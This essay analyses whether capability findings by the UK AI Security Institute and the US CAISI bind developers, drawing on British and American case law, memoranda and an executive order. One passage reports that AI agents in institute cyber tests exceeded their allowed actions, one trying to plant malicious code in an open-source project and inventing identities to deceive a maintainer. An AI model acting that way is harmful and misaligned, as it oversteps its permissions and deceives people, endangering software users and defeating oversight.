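# The legal force of findings by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

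## The two institutes and what makes a government finding binding

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are small government bodies that test the most capable AI models and report on what those models can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give them models, often before release. Staff try to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards hold. No Act of Parliament or of Congress establishes either body or sets out its duties and powers. Ministers and officials set both of them up, and have since renamed and reorganised them. The legal effect of a finding, meaning any conclusion by either body about what an AI system can do or how safe it is, therefore depends very largely on powers held by others.

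### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that began work in April 2023, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of national AI policies. Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The founding document was *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament but which does not make law. It gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and sharing information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis.

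Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The OECD entry gives January, but Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, dated the announcement to 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference. In the ministerial statement that followed, which appears in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better described what the team had always done. He said it worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not focus on deciding what counts as bias. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which DSIT listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early testing priorities. A minister had changed the remit, or at least its emphasis,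 by making a statement, and no Act needed amending because none contained the remit.

The institute's place in government has changed in the same way. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to break up DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of 22 July, announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

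The AI Security Institute seems to have moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which announced the institute's new vice-chair in September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT that autumn, but the page looks out of date. The move has limited legal significance because the institute had no statutory powers to transfer.

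### CAISI

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, and it is not a regulator. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The US centre has since taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name was already in use on 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center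 for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. "SI systems" in the centre's recent documents therefore means AI systems in general, whether or not they surpass people. Much of the centre's published work still uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, which is more convenient to keep.

CAISI remains inside NIST. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide that it attributes to "NIST CAISSI". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting head since July 2026, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. However, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office.

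CAISI has a much smaller budget than the UK institute, though published comparisons differ. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer used a higher figure for CAISI. To the same $10 million, it added half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. The two ratios imply UK budgets of about $80 million and a little under $90 million, so a budget between those figures fits both reports.

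Larger sums in British announcements cover much more than the institute. For instance, the £500 million of new money in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff at the institute in its annual report for 2025 to 2026, and Transformer reported that the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

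### What the tests produce

Much of what the institutes publish reports measurements. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. It found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI assessed the same two models in 2026.

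Other results help developers repair their models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute measures capabilities and recommends ways to reduce risk, and that its tests had exposed many vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Transformer noted that the technical documents accompanying OpenAI and Anthropic's GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found and none from CAISI. According to DSIT, the UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of the 2025 to 2026 reporting year.

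CAISI has a broader official list of tasks. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for national security risks, compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. It is also supposed to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

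Either institute can download an open-weight model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to access a closed one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the UK institute has no legal power to compel access. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and access took 17 days to resume.

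DSIT warned in its 2023 paper that evaluations might not find the limits of a system's capabilities. It said the institute would not aim to designate any system "safe", and that others would make decisions about release.

### Four legal roles for a finding

Whether a finding binds anyone depends on whether a legal rule attaches a consequence to it and on who decides that the consequence follows. It has little to do with how good the test was. Everyday findings differ a good deal in how binding they are.

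Some government findings have legal effect as soon as an official makes them. A vehicle examiner in Britain who stops a lorry and finds its brakes dangerous can issue a prohibition notice at the roadside. From that moment it is an offence to drive the lorry on the road until an examiner lifts the notice. No court or minister has to agree first, because the Road Traffic Act 1988 gives the examiner this power.

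Some statutes require one person's finding before another person can act, but leave the second person free not to act. In England and Wales, detaining someone in hospital under the Mental Health Act 1983 ordinarily requires written recommendations from two doctors. The application itself usually comes from a specially approved professional, often a social worker, who must reach an independent judgement and can decline to apply even when both doctors recommend detention. The doctors' finding would bind that professional if the Act required an application whenever two doctors recommended detention.

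A finding can also serve as evidence. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over damp, and each side brings a surveyor's report. The judge may prefer one report or believe neither in full. A persuasive surveyor may decide the outcome in practice, but it is the judge's order that changes the parties' rights.

Some government findings inform the public but have no legal role. ABC News compared AI testing to the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A car with a mediocre crash rating can stay on sale, though buyers who read the rating can choose another car. The agency also sets national safety standards. The crash tests for these may look much like the rating tests, but a manufacturer may not sell a new car that fails a standard, because a statute passed by Congress forbids it.

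A binding finding, then, is either a decision like the vehicle examiner's or a condition that obliges the next official to act. Evidence and information do not bind, however much attention they get. Information can become evidence even if the finding itself doesn't change, as the surveyor's report on the damp does when somebody sues.

Information can still lead a government to act. In late November 2026 the UK institute's directors wrote to Burnham to brief him on the growing risks from AI, and at his request the institute published the text as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. On the day of publication Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that nations had to "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair,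 and asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible. Neither the letter nor the speech placed a new legal duty on any company.

### A threshold for automated AI research

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule, plan or promise requires action. Developers write such thresholds into their own safety policies, and the US government has a classified one for cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409.

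Automated AI research is research and engineering that AI systems do, with little or no human help, to produce better AI systems. A threshold for it would be based on how much of that work a system can complete and how much help it needs. A tester might give the system an idea for improving another model and see whether it can design the experiment, write and debug the code, run it and draw the right conclusion, as a skilled engineer would over days or weeks.

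A test of AI research falls within the UK institute's original plans. Under the heading of loss of control, DSIT wrote in 2023 that evaluations might track the ability to use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which could bring rapid advances. CAISI's task list is less explicit. It focuses on demonstrable risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and its wording neither rules out nor calls for a test of AI research.

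In November, after conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, Burnham said that the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involves "little or no human at all", which he called a tipping point. A lawyer would find it hard to use this statement as a finding, because he named no model or level of ability and was describing what might happen.

Suppose one of the two institutes tests a model, M, and declares that M can do a research engineer's work unaided, meaning that M can build and run the experiments behind an AI company's next models without a human correcting or finishing the work. The declaration describes M's ability but does not instruct M's developer, a minister or anyone else to act. Any duty on the developer to pause, report or hold M back must come from a statute, an official who already has the power to impose it, or a promise the developer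 has made.

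## The view that findings are only advice: the United Kingdom

If the UK institute made that declaration about model M, the simplest legal view is that it would have given the government advice. This view rests on the institute's legal status and on how little a government department can do to a company without an Act of Parliament.

### Officials act for their minister

The institute is part of a government department and has no legal personality, so it cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name. A company that wanted to challenge one of its reports in court would have to bring the claim against the responsible minister or department.

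The law also treats what officials do for their minister as the minister's own act. The rule is named after *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 Court of Appeal case. Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and an assistant secretary in the ministry, acting for them, took over Carltona's factory. The company argued that a commissioner should have made the decision in person. Lord Greene disagreed, saying that ministers had so many functions that "no minister could ever personally attend to them". The UK Supreme Court quoted this passage in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Later judges have described the official as the minister's alter ego, according to FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), a barristers' briefing. The official can do only what the minister could do, and does not receive a separate power as a delegate would.

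In *Carltona*, the commissioners could take the company's factory because regulations gave them the power to do so. No Act gives a minister the power to change what an AI developer may do by declaring that its system has crossed a capability threshold, so an institute official acting on the minister's behalf cannot have that power either.

### What the government can do without an Act

No Act of Parliament authorises the government to run the institute, and lawyers disagree about where its authority to do so comes from. In a case about Somerset County Council reported in 1995, Mr Justice Laws said that individuals may do anything the law does not prohibit, whereas public bodies need positive legal authority for whatever they do. Read literally, this would stop the institute's staff from testing a model or publishing a blog post unless a law allowed it.

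The legal scholar Bruce Harris argues for a more permissive theory, in which the government has a "third source" of authority besides statutes and the royal prerogative (the Crown's historic powers, such as making treaties). Under this third source, the government has the same liberty as an ordinary person in some matters, such as distributing information and entering into contracts. Civil servants have long known a similar idea as the Ram doctrine, after a 1945 memorandum by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative drafter. *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (Public Law for Everyone, 2013) defends Harris's theory, arguing that its limits make it safe. The government may not use this liberty to break an existing law or interfere with anyone's legal rights, and it loses the liberty where Parliament has legislated on the same subject.

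On Harris's theory, the institute is in much the same legal position as an ordinary person. An ordinary person can download an open-weight model, test it and publish the results. They can also ask OpenAI for early access to a closed model, but have no legal complaint if OpenAI refuses. The institute's staff could not lawfully enter a developer's data centre without permission, just as the King's messengers could not lawfully search John Entick's house for seditious papers in 1762. In *Entick v Carrington*, the court held that a Secretary of State's warrant was no defence to trespass, because no law had authorised him to issue it.

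The most useful modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *New London College Limited v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). Colleges needed a sponsor licence from the Home Office to bring in students from outside Europe. The conditions for getting and keeping one were in guidance that the Home Secretary had never put before Parliament. New London College lost its licence and argued that the conditions were unlawful, but the court rejected that argument.

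Lord Sumption, with whom three of the other four judges agreed, said that the Crown has some general administrative powers to carry on the ordinary business of government without a statute. He called their extent and legal basis "controversial" and did not resolve the question, because he thought the Immigration Act 1971 implied a power to vet sponsors. But he said that without specific statutory authority, the Home Secretary could not adopt measures that were coercive or infringed other people's legal rights. The licensing scheme did neither, because no college had to join. Its rules were "conditions of participation", and a college that wanted the advantages of a licence could not complain about having to follow them.

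Lord Carnwath agreed with the result but doubted that ministers have any such power beyond the prerogative and what an Act gives them. His doubts matter more for the institute than they did for the colleges, because the Home Secretary could rely on an Act, whereas the institute has no Act from which a court might imply a power to test AI models. Its legal basis is therefore somewhat less secure than the sponsor scheme's, although it is hard to see whose rights a test violates when the developer has agreed to it.

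The dispute makes little difference to whether a finding is binding. Harris and Lord Sumption would both let the institute test and publish, but not coerce a developer. If Lord Carnwath is right, ministers can do even less without an Act of Parliament. The institute could not lawfully order M's developer to stop using M under any of these views.

However, "coercive" has a narrow meaning here. Lord Sumption accepted that some colleges might be unable to operate as functioning businesses without a licence, but still regarded the scheme as voluntary. Ministers could use the same reasoning to attach conditions to things they are free to give or withhold. For instance, they might have departments buy AI services only from developers whose models the institute had tested. Subject to procurement law, this could make a bad finding very expensive for a developer without any new Act. The developer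 would still have no duty to change its model and could sell to other customers.

### How a technical judgement acquires legal force

Officials' technical judgements about machines sometimes have serious legal consequences. In the 1960s Parliament allowed the police to breath-test drivers with a type of device that the Home Secretary had approved, and to arrest drivers who failed. In *R v Skinner* (1968), which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Adams*, the Court of Appeal held that an official could approve the device on the Home Secretary's behalf. The official's judgement affected drivers because an Act had made approval a condition of the test.

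The institute's staff also form opinions about machines, but no Act attaches legal consequences to them. DSIT seems to have intended this. It wrote in the 2023 founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It expected the tests to help governments and companies make better decisions and to give early warning of the most concerning risks. The AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation that exists "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". Its website lists AI systems' ability to do AI research among its research areas, so a declaration about M would be part of its work of informing others.

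Ministers have described the institute in similar terms. In an April 2026 answer published by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said its role was to build an evidence base and inform government decision-making. In January a minister had told the House of Lords that the regulation of AI by existing regulators "will be informed by the AISI findings", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Narayan also told a parliamentary committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help it use its regulatory functions well. On his account, Ofcom decides how to use the knowledge the institute provides.

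These statements matter because no Act has given the institute's work legal force and nobody in government has claimed that the institute can bind a company. If an Act did give the work legal force, the statements would not stop a court from finding so.

The institute's tests of 25 to 28 July 2026 produced serious findings but changed no one's legal duties. In 122 runs of cybersecurity tasks, the institute recorded 19 actions that went beyond what it had allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. The institute had given the agents internet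 access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results do not transfer directly to ordinary use. Even if they did, publishing them would not have obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. Testing remained voluntary, and Narayan would say only that legislation was possible.

People who want stronger rules also tend to accept that findings have no legal force at present. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, complained that the government's testing was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a "power to stop". The committee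 also listed controls on training and on internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own business, which is where M would do most of its AI research.

The view that findings are only advice is weaker when a minister already has a relevant statutory power. Under the *Carltona* rule, an official can often exercise such a power in the minister's name. In *Golden Chemicals* (1976), another case reviewed in *Adams*, an inspector in the Department of Trade used the Secretary of State's power to ask a court to wind up a company. The judge accepted that this could seriously damage the company, but held that the Secretary of State need not decide personally. In principle, the same official could test a model and sign an order about it. The order would bind the developer because the statute authorised it, even if the test were its only basis.

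Whether a court would let an official decide for the minister depends on the Act. In *Adams*, a junior minister had signed an order in 1973 to detain Gerry Adams without trial. The UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the case himself, because the legislation separated the decision from the signing of the order. Lord Kerr said that courts should look at the legislation's framework and language, and at the gravity of the consequences. He preferred not to presume that officials may act for the minister, but he left the point open. An order to stop using a leading AI model would be serious enough that a careful department would ask the minister to decide.

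The institute's move to the Cabinet Office adds a practical obstacle. Judges have generally applied the *Carltona* rule to officials in the minister's own department. In the same reorganisation, the government moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for national security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the enlarged business department. If a takeover of M's developer raised concerns, the institute would probably have to send its finding to the business department for officials there to act on. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Narayan works across both departments. That might make the exchange quicker, but it would not give the institute the unit's powers.

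### The memoranda with developers

A company can agree to duties that no Act imposes. Between February and December 2025, the government published memoranda of understanding with four AI developers. The memoranda are mostly about economic growth and the use of AI in public services, with a short passage on security. In all four, the parties state that the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

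The most detailed agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The parties are Google and the Secretary of State, "acting on behalf of the Crown". The institute is not a party, as expected of a body with no legal personality. Google DeepMind is to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchange information with it about, among other things, signs that AI progress is accelerating, which could well include evidence of automated AI research. The arrangement lasts 36 months. The parties do not specify how early Google DeepMind must give access, which versions of a model the access covers, or what happens if the company refuses.

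The passages on security in the other memoranda are vaguer:

- In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties say they will continue their research collaboration on capabilities and security risks through the institute. They do not mention access to models.
- The parties to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) say that their work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.
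- Cohere, a Canadian developer, may explore research collaborations with the institute under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025).

Developers have given more access than these texts require. According to eWeek, Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving the institute recent core models before release. But companies can withdraw access that they give voluntarily. When the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from the institute, they could do so without breaking any binding term of these memoranda.

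None of the four government memoranda has a term on publishing the institute's findings. They also contain no capability threshold, and no promise to pause or report if the institute finds that a model has crossed one. Google DeepMind also announced a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025. Isaac and Larter (2025) said in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it would involve joint reports and publications. These would share the results of joint research, which is different from a promise that the institute may publish an unwelcome finding about one of the company's models.

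### Whether a promise or practice could become enforceable

If a public body makes someone a clear promise or follows a settled practice, a court may hold it to what it led that person to expect, even without a contract. Lawyers call this a legitimate expectation. The leading case on practice concerned GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, where the government had regularly consulted trade unions about changes to working conditions. In 1984 it banned union membership there without consulting anyone. The Law Lords held that the practice would ordinarily have entitled the unions to consultation, but that the government's national security reasons outweighed that entitlement.

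A government cannot use this doctrine to make a developer continue a practice. Courts apply it to public authorities, and AI companies do not become public authorities merely by letting officials test their products. The institute could test hundreds of models without gaining a right of access to the next one. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan described the testing as "voluntary collaboration" in October 2025, which makes it even harder to argue that the practice had become a duty.

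A developer might have more success against the government. Suppose the institute had always shown developers a draft and given them two weeks to correct mistakes, but then published its finding about M without warning. M's developer could argue that it was entitled to the usual two weeks. The clause in the memoranda about legal effect would not automatically defeat this argument, because the doctrine of legitimate expectation exists partly to deal with promises that are not contracts. The government could reply, as it did in the GCHQ case, that national security justified departing from its usual practice. Even if the developer won, it would usually get only a chance to comment, and the institute could then publish the same finding.

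Courts have occasionally enforced the substance of a promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had told a small group of severely disabled patients that they could live in a particular home for as long as they chose, and the Court of Appeal held the authority to that promise. The government has published nothing so definite about AI testing. In 2023 DSIT said that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with regulators, companies and the public, and it qualified the sharing of test results with other countries on grounds of safety and security. Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, as Parallel Parliament recorded. A campaign group that sued for publication of a finding about M would struggle to identify a promise the government had broken.

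An ordinary contract would be a much better way to bind a developer. The parties to the memoranda could still sign one, because they stated that the memoranda did not affect any binding agreements. The government could offer a developer computing power or classified threat information in return for a promise to withhold any model that the institute judged able to do a research engineer's work unaided. If the terms were clear enough, a court could enforce them, and a finding about M would then have legal consequences without an Act, though only for a developer that had signed.

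## The view that findings are only advice: the United States

American lawyers can reach a similar conclusion by a different route. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. CAISI has no founding statute. If it declared that M could do a research engineer's work unaided, any power to bind M's developer by that declaration would have to come from the statutes of NIST, its parent agency.

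### What Congress lets NIST do

In the U.S. Code, Congress describes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" within the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, may develop methods for testing equipment and systems, advise government and industry on technical problems, publish technical data and work with private organisations on voluntary standards. NIST's power to "certify" covers measuring instruments, measurement standards and reference materials. For instance, a steelmaker can check its instruments against a steel sample that NIST sells with a certificate of composition, but it doesn't need the certificate to sell steel.

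A second section of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in January 2021, covers AI. It lets NIST's director support research and voluntary standards on the safety of AI systems, including benchmarks and auditing methods. The director may also set up testbeds to study how systems fail. Congress also told NIST to develop a risk management framework for AI. The framework had to be voluntary, and it could not require anyone to buy or use particular technology products.

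These provisions give CAISI's testing a stronger legal basis than the UK institute's. Lord Carnwath doubted that British ministers could do much without a statute, but Congress has authorised NIST to measure AI systems and report on them. However, neither section lets NIST demand a model from a developer, order changes to it or impose a fine. Congress usually provides for orders, penalties and appeals when it wants an agency to control a product, but it provided for none here.

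The best textual support for the opposite view is in the first section of NIST's statute, where Congress allows "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the statute's purposes. A lawyer might argue that ordering a developer to stop using M is one such action, but the Supreme Court rejected a stronger argument of this type in 2021. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned many evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic, relying on a statute that let officials make the regulations they judged necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. That statute then listed examples such as fumigation and pest extermination.

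In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Supreme Court thought the examples in the statute showed the kind of measure Congress had in mind. It added that Congress must speak clearly to give an agency powers of vast economic and political significance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could at least point to an express power to make and enforce regulations, while NIST's lawyers would have to rely on a list of functions that begins with helping industry improve quality.

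Congress set stricter limits on one part of NIST's work, the voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids. In that work, NIST may not tell companies how to design a technology product, and no federal, state or local agency may regulate anyone using information that companies share for it. This limit on using shared information probably doesn't cover most of what developers give CAISI, because testing a model is different from writing standards for power companies. But it suggests why Congress might want to keep NIST's role advisory, since companies will share more with NIST if regulators can't use what they share.

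### What a president can add

A president can tell NIST's staff what to test, but cannot give them power over companies unless Congress has granted it. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would halt steel production and ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman. Justice Black wrote that the power to issue the order had to come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the court found it in neither.

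An executive order can still impose duties on companies if the president uses a power that Congress has granted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

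Orders to the government's own staff need much less authority. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt his term "Super Intelligence". Federal officials have to follow the order, but newspapers and AI companies can still write "AI".

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He cited the Constitution and laws of the United States in general terms as his authority, and named no statute that would let him impose duties on developers. The word "binding" appears only in section 2(c), which directs CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to issue Binding Operational Directives. These are compulsory instructions to federal agencies, not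 AI companies, about protecting their own computers, and a separate statute authorises them.

Section 3 deals with new models. Under section 3(a), officials must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump gave this determination to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications. The lead departments must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, on section 3 as a whole. But NIST is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about the determination itself, and the order does not mention CAISI.

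The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only determines the threshold or also decides which models have passed it. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, and Trump did not say who decides that a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both, and objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to covered models. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision about a model.

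A CAISI finding about M therefore could not make M a covered frontier model. The NSA might be interested in the finding, but the agency's threshold is for hacking ability. In principle, a model could be excellent at research engineering and still fall below that threshold.

Even if M passed the NSA's threshold, its developer would have no duty under the order. Under section 3(b), the departments are to design "a voluntary framework" with developers. A developer could use the framework to find out whether a model counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Because the 30 days precede a planned release, the period might never begin if the developer kept M for its own research.

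In section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated that nothing in section 3 authorises what developers would have most reason to fear, "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) repeated this limit in its summary of the order and said the government would get an "early look" at certain powerful models.

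The disclaimer covers only powers that someone might claim section 3 grants. Section 5(a) preserves the authority that departments already have by law. The Commerce Department, for example, kept its power over exports and used it against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order.

Section 5(c) is a standard clause under which the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. It mainly makes it harder for developers to sue. They have no duties under the order because Trump imposed none, not because section 5(c) protects them. If officials leaked a developer's secrets after a test, the developer could not sue under the confidentiality terms in section 3(b) and would need to rely on another law. It also could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

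The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, supports this reading. It says the order stops short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It also suggests that Congress might consider whether to require testing before release, which Congress would have little reason to do if the order already required it.

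### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

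Several large technology companies went to Washington the next day to read the current draft. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. The White House had also not explained how developers would submit models, how officials would test them or what they might recommend afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

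By 9 September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, which briefly lost access to new American models in September.

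Secrecy would make the framework hard to enforce even if officials wanted to treat it as law. Federal agencies generally have to publish their rules in the Federal Register. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that fails to publish such a rule cannot hold it against someone who had no actual notice of it. The exceptions for properly classified material would not apply, because the framework is unclassified. This argument would not help the companies that read the framework in August much, because they had notice. They could argue more simply that the government invited them to take part and did not compel them, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

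In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Evidently they did not think the framework had already done this. If the advisory view is right, the administration could not do it through CAISI, and the senators would need Congress to pass a law.

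Some critics think "voluntary" is a misleading word for what has happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that Trump's order was really setting up an involuntary preapproval system. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Its argument depends mainly on the order of events. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model broadly in July, after the administration said it could. On this account, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew what might happen if it refused.

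The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted a milder version of this in June. It said that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected practice once many companies join, and that those that stay out may face informal pressure.

The critics make a good case that the government can influence when a developer releases a model, but they do not show that a finding by CAISI has legal force. Export law required Anthropic to comply, while OpenAI agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress itself complains that Trump took control of releases without "any explicit statutory authority from Congress", and people who hold the advisory view would agree that he lacked it.

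### Agreements with developers

A developer could also take on duties by agreement. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

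CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let CAISI test models before and after their public release and do related research. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST described the result as "voluntary product improvements",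 which suggests that a developer who learns of a weakness from CAISI is free not to fix it.

NIST summarised the agreements without publishing their terms, so some may contain enforceable clauses. Congress lets NIST sign contracts and cooperative research agreements, and a contract could oblige either side to keep test results confidential. A developer is unlikely to have also promised to shelve a model whenever CAISI found that it could automate AI research, and nothing in the announcements suggests such a promise. NIST may make contracts only to further its purposes as a measurement laboratory, so a court might also ask how those purposes required one.

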